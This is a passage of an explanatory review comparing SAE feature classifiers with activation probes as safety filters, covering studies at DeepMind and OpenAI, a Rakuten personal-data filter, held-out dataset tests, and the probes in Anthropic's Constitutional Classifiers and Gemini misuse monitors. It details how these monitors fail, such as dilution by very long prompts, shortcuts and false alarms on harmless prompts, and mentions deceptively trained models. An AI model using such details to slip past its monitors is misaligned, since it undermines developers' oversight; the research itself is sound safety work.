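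The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research for the time being. They called their own result disheartening but not enough by itself to justify the change. They also considered the MIT-led study and other work in which SAEs had done poorly at removing knowledge from models and steering their behavior. They still expected to use SAEs to explore puzzling behavior and debug datasets, but suspected that the field had put too much effort into them. They turned to other topics, including comparing models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. The probes had also surprised them, and they expected developers to find many uses for monitors that need so little compute on the most capable models.

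### Better results for features at OpenAI

In April 2025, Tillman and Mossing obtained their favorable result for max-pooled features using a large SAE with 512,000 features. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat. Unlike Anthropic, they added no text related to the classification tasks, so their result suggests that features can outperform baselines without such text.

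Relatively few features were enough for this advantage. Classifiers with about 1,000 features generally worked best, but 10 were competitive for harassment when training data was plentiful. The exception to the advantage was film-review sentiment, where max-pooled features did worse than last-token probes when labels were scarce. Using features from the last token alone worked better there. Tillman and Mossing inferred that most of the evidence about sentiment comes at the end of a review and that pooling adds noise.

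Tillman and Mossing got even better results with few labels by adding a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and training a probe on the model's activations at the last token. The question probably makes the model concentrate the relevant information there, so the probe has less to learn. With abundant labels, this prompted probe and the pooled features performed about equally well, and combining them helped little. A prompted probe requires the model to process the passage again with the question attached, whereas an ordinary probe or a feature classifier reuses existing activations. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommended prompted probes to developers who can run the extra computation, and features to those who cannot but can train an SAE in advance.

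Their tests on unfamiliar data were less encouraging for features. They tested harassment and violence classifiers under two shifts, from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations. In two of the four cases, feature classifiers did worse on the new data than last-token probes that had scored the same on familiar data. Prompted probes matched or beat the last-token probes in all four.

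These results may not fully offset the negative studies. The moderation tests were small, with 522 passages each, of which 149 contained harassment and 222 contained violence. Tillman and Mossing plotted their scores as curves and did not give exact values. More importantly, their activation probes used either the last token or the highest value of each coordinate. They did not try an attention probe, which had removed much of the features' advantage in the MIT-led tests.

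### Would a perfect SAE have passed?

After the DeepMind post, Nanda, its senior author, argued on X that a complete and crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have done better at the task. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed. He expected that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable features might not produce classifiers that generalize much better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiments instead tested whether a classifier generalizes better if it depends on only a few sensible concepts. He thought the case for that idea had always been somewhat weak, and that its failure counted against interpretability in general more than against SAEs.

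Both teams that reported negative results had partly conceded this. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that even a model's true features might give only a mild advantage, and Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become less sure that an optimal SAE should win on unfamiliar data.

Marks considered it a fair test to let people use their understanding of the features to remove those they judge irrelevant or keep only those they judge relevant. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies but relied on gender. They removed the gender-related features without using data in which profession varied independently of gender. Marks acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words from the text had since turned out to work well too.

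Small versions of his test already existed, with modest results. When Bricken and colleagues removed the academic-formatting feature, scores on human-written prompts did not change. Kantamneni and colleagues gained a few hundredths by pruning, although a language model made the judgments. The DeepMind team believed they had in effect done the same by cleaning their data, and the cleaning helped activation probes as much as features.

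Nanda replied to Marks that more than this one experiment had changed his mind. Several other practical tests had failed, SAEs had shown many defects, and the successes seemed to him niche or contrived. He also defended the choice of task, because detecting harmful intent matters in practice. He would have been content with features that came close to the probes, but he thought a large gap implied that the SAE had not found the right concepts. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the post, agreed with most of what Marks wrote and had lowered his expectations of interpretability more broadly, but still thought SAEs had delivered too little for the effort put into them.

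Nanda thought SAEs were most promising for discovery and generating hypotheses. Peng, Movva and colleagues later generalized this view in *Position* (2026), arguing that the negative results mostly concern tasks where the researcher already knows which concept to look for, and that SAEs are much better at finding concepts nobody had thought to label.

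## Deployed filters and tests on unseen datasets, late 2025 to 2026

The tests of early 2025 used benchmark datasets, and activation probes did better than feature classifiers in most of them. Later that year, a company deployed a feature classifier because it had outperformed competing activation probes on real messages.

### A filter for personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. It worked with Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Staff of both companies described the filter in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) and called it the first known business use of SAEs to guard a language model.

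The filter reads the activations of a second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the model that answers the user. An SAE converts each token's layer 12 activations into 32,768 feature values, and a classifier then labels the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Because every token gets its own label, the filter needs no pooling, so any advantage features had in this test did not come from pooling.

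The team trained every classifier on synthetic messages in English and Japanese to avoid training on customers' personal data. They then tested the classifiers on real messages and looked mainly at recall, the share of personal items a filter finds, because they considered a missed item worse than a false alarm. The feature classifier had higher recall than the activation probes, including attention probes, and its performance dropped less from synthetic to real text. Features had shown no such advantage on the human-written prompts in the October 2024 study.

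The two main classifiers differed in more than their inputs. The team tried logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, and kept the best one for each input. Both chosen methods used trees, which tend to favor features as inputs. Attention probes do not have this disadvantage, but they also did worse on the real messages, even after extensive tuning.

The team also tried a more conventional method, fine-tuning DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, to label the tokens directly. DeBERTa had the same recall as the feature classifier when a filter had to mark exactly the right tokens, and higher recall when marking half of an item was enough. Goodfire conceded that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. It argued that a company already running the second model can add feature classifiers for other kinds of content at almost no cost and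 without affecting the existing ones, but this is equally true of activation probes.

The team also compared the feature classifier with prompting a model to find the personal data. They scored both by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that are personal data. Prompting Llama 3.1 8B gave an F1 of 51%, while the feature classifier reached 96% using the same model's activations. Larger models did about as well as the classifier when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 500 times as much. This is good evidence for reading a model's activations instead of its answers, but not for SAEs in particular, since the team left activation probes out of this comparison and noted that they offer the same savings.

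The team had not expected features to win, given the results of Kantamneni and colleagues and of Smith and colleagues, and suggested several reasons:

- The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier tests.
- Their SAE had 8 features per activation coordinate, where most earlier work used 32. Larger SAEs tend to split a concept into narrower features, which may generalize poorly from a small training set.
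- The filter labeled individual tokens, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts.
- Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

The team's results on synthetic data also fit the last explanation, since features beat activations in Japanese and in the mixture of languages, but not in English alone. The team used different SAEs for these tests, so language may not be the only cause.

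The team said that the filter's features were very interpretable but did not publish that analysis. Their case for using features is therefore based on accuracy, whereas the most distinctive benefit in the October 2024 study was that features exposed a flaw in the training data.

### Holding out whole datasets

A classifier can score well on a benchmark by learning which dataset each prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied this problem with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Most of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognizes the style of the Enron emails, for instance, can label them harmless without assessing their content.

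Researchers usually test on a random share of the prompts, but this does not reveal the shortcut because the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Fomin instead trained on all the datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC of an activation probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912. For three other models, it fell by between 0.08 and about 0.17.

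Whether features or activations did better on unseen datasets depended on the model:

| Model | Measure | Activation probe | Feature classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AUC | 0.912 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Accuracy | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Accuracy | 68.3% | 76.2% |

Most of the accuracy gap on Llama 3.1 8B comes from one large dataset, in which attackers hide instructions in emails, code and tables. On that dataset, the activation probe classified 63% of prompts correctly and the feature classifier 26%. After Fomin merged two related datasets for testing, 17 remained, and the feature classifier was more accurate on nine of them.

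The reversal on Gemma may be due more to the cutoff than to the features. Gemma's activation probe had an AUC of 0.920, slightly higher than Llama's, so it ranked prompts well. Its low accuracy suggests that the standard cutoff of 0.5 was badly placed for the unseen datasets. An AUC for Gemma's feature classifier would have resolved the question, but Fomin did not report one.

Fomin also used the held-out datasets to check individual features. For each feature, he compared its weight w in a classifier trained on everything with its weight w₋ᵢ after retraining without dataset i:

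retention = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. Its weight falls to 0.5 when one particular dataset is left out, but stays at 1.8 or above when any other dataset is left out. Its retention is 0.5 / 2.0, or 0.25, and most of its apparent value came from that one dataset. Fomin treated features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma. The share is sensitive to the cutoff, and on Llama it ranges from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

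Removing these features barely changed the results. On Llama the AUC fell by 0.1 percentage points, and on Gemma accuracy rose by 0.7 points. The Llama SAE has 131,072 features, so many others can supply the same information. When Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's source dataset, it was right 96.6% of the time using features and 89.1% using activations. A prompt's source is evidently at least as easy to read from SAE features as from activations.

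Some of the information that identifies a dataset may also help detect attacks. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. He tried seven remedies in all, including changing how much each dataset counted in training, and none closed the gap.

A developer who sees a flaw in a classifier therefore may not be able to fix it by deleting a feature. The October 2024 study had a similar case, in which removing the academic-formatting feature did not change the scores on human-written prompts.

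### Features as explanations

Features could still help explain a verdict to a reviewer, if the explanation is accurate. The usual method multiplies each feature's activity by its weight and lists the largest products. Fomin also multiplied each product by the feature's retention, to rank features that depended on one dataset lower. This changed the top 20 features for 98% of the 1,000 prompts he examined. He did not ask people to judge whether the new lists were better.

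It is also uncertain whether a feature that classifies well represents a concept the language model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. One had fixed random directions in its decoder, another had them in its encoder, and in the third the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

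For each concept, such as a profession, a language or a news topic, the researchers trained a classifier on a single feature, the one whose average score differed most between positive and negative examples. Accuracy was 0.69 for the partly random SAEs and 0.72 for the ordinary ones, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They argued that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Short descriptions generated by a language model predicted where features would be active with an accuracy of 0.87 for the partly random SAEs and 0.90 for the ordinary ones.

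These SAEs were only partly random, however. In the third version, a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees and the encoder trained normally, so the SAE could still learn a good deal. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues presented their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. A description that correctly predicts which prompts activate a feature may be enough for finding flaws in a dataset, but a claim that the feature reveals why the model treats a prompt as dangerous needs stronger evidence.

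A second SAE trained on the same model may not yield the same features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the language model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They traced this to a single direction that accounts for most of the variation in the activations. Each SAE rebuilds that direction from a different set of features. In the affected models, removing the direction from the activations before training raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The problem also depends on the SAE's design. With the basic ReLU and sparsity penalty, at least 95% of the top features recurred in every model tested.

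When a prompt's format changes, a feature's effect on a classifier's score depends on both its weight and how much its activity changes. A feature with a weight of 5 whose activity changes by 0.01 moves the score by 0.05, while one with a weight of 0.5 whose activity changes by 2 moves it by 1. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, added irrelevant context or formatting to prompts and measured which features changed. In their safety classifiers on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the features with the most consistent changes contributed about twice as much to these shifts in score as the features with the largest weights, so a reviewer who looks only at the largest weights could miss them.

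### False alarms from activation probes

Activation probes can also respond to superficial properties of a prompt. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026), Tsatsos trained probes on four models with the 450 prompts of XSTest, which pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones in similar words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" On XSTest, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's.

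Tsatsos then tested the probes on prompts from other sources. They flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts and 0–3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Their lead over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. A cutoff that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in the new set.

The probes were small and used a default cutoff, so their false-alarm rates are not a good estimate of a carefully developed filter's. Tsatsos did not test feature classifiers on the same prompts, and those classifiers might do no better. But the results suggest that a developer should not use a simple probe to refuse requests without a further check.

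### The probes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic generates from written rules. They target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the October 2024 experiments covered part of this subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that begins with a linear probe. Two of the October 2024 authors, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, also worked on this version.

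The probe uses raw activations from every layer of the model and no SAE. The paper cites the October 2024 study only as related work. During training, the probe scores each token and averages the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm. The training labels apply to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. The training loss therefore weights each position in proportion to exp(z), where z is the average score at that position. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful conversation adds little to the loss.

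Such a probe takes very little compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that one covering every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter language model. By the same arithmetic, computing a million SAE features from activations with 4,096 coordinates would also take about 8 billion operations. A classifier that needs only 100 features could skip most of this computation if its SAE scores each feature independently, but the developer would still have to train the SAE first.

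The probe screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so the second stage cleared roughly 99% of what the probe had marked as suspicious.

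| Anthropic's system | Compute relative to previous generation | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe mainly reduced the system's compute use, to about an eighth of what the two-stage system used without a probe, while the refusal rate rose slightly. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), Anthropic put the total at roughly 1% extra compute, down from 23.7% for its first published version. It described the probe as building on its interpretability research.

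Google DeepMind also chose raw activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They reported that their findings had informed the misuse probes Google runs in Gemini products.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of the harmful requests in very long ones. The formula for the attention weights suggests that the many irrelevant tokens diluted the relevant ones. In the earlier three-token example, one relevant token received most of the weight and the prompt scored 3.95. With 999,999 irrelevant tokens instead of two, that token's weight falls to about 0.00015 and the score to 0.0006. Kramár and colleagues calculated the weighted average within every stretch of ten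 tokens and used the highest average as the score, which in this example is 3.77. Their chosen probe, which used this method, missed 3% of the harmful requests in long prompts.

They compared the probe's false alarms with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the same requests:

| Harmless prompts | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
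| Very long coding requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short cybersecurity questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Conversations about cybersecurity | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The probe did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash on ordinary coding requests and better on harmless questions about security. It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the overall error was lower than with either method alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

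Neither developer included a feature classifier in its main comparison. Their choices show that raw activations are good enough for filters at this scale, but not how well features would have done in the same systems.

### Research priorities at the two companies

The Gemini probes fit a broader change at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that his team had moved over the previous year from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward "pragmatic" interpretability. The team now works directly on problems it considers important for developing advanced AI safely, and measures its progress on practical test tasks. Nanda expected much of this work to fall outside the traditional scope of the field. He and Conmy, who had defended the decision to put less effort into SAEs, co-wrote the paper on Gemini probes.

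In June 2026, Anthropic was still publishing early results on new SAE designs, including some that work with averages over a whole turn of a conversation.
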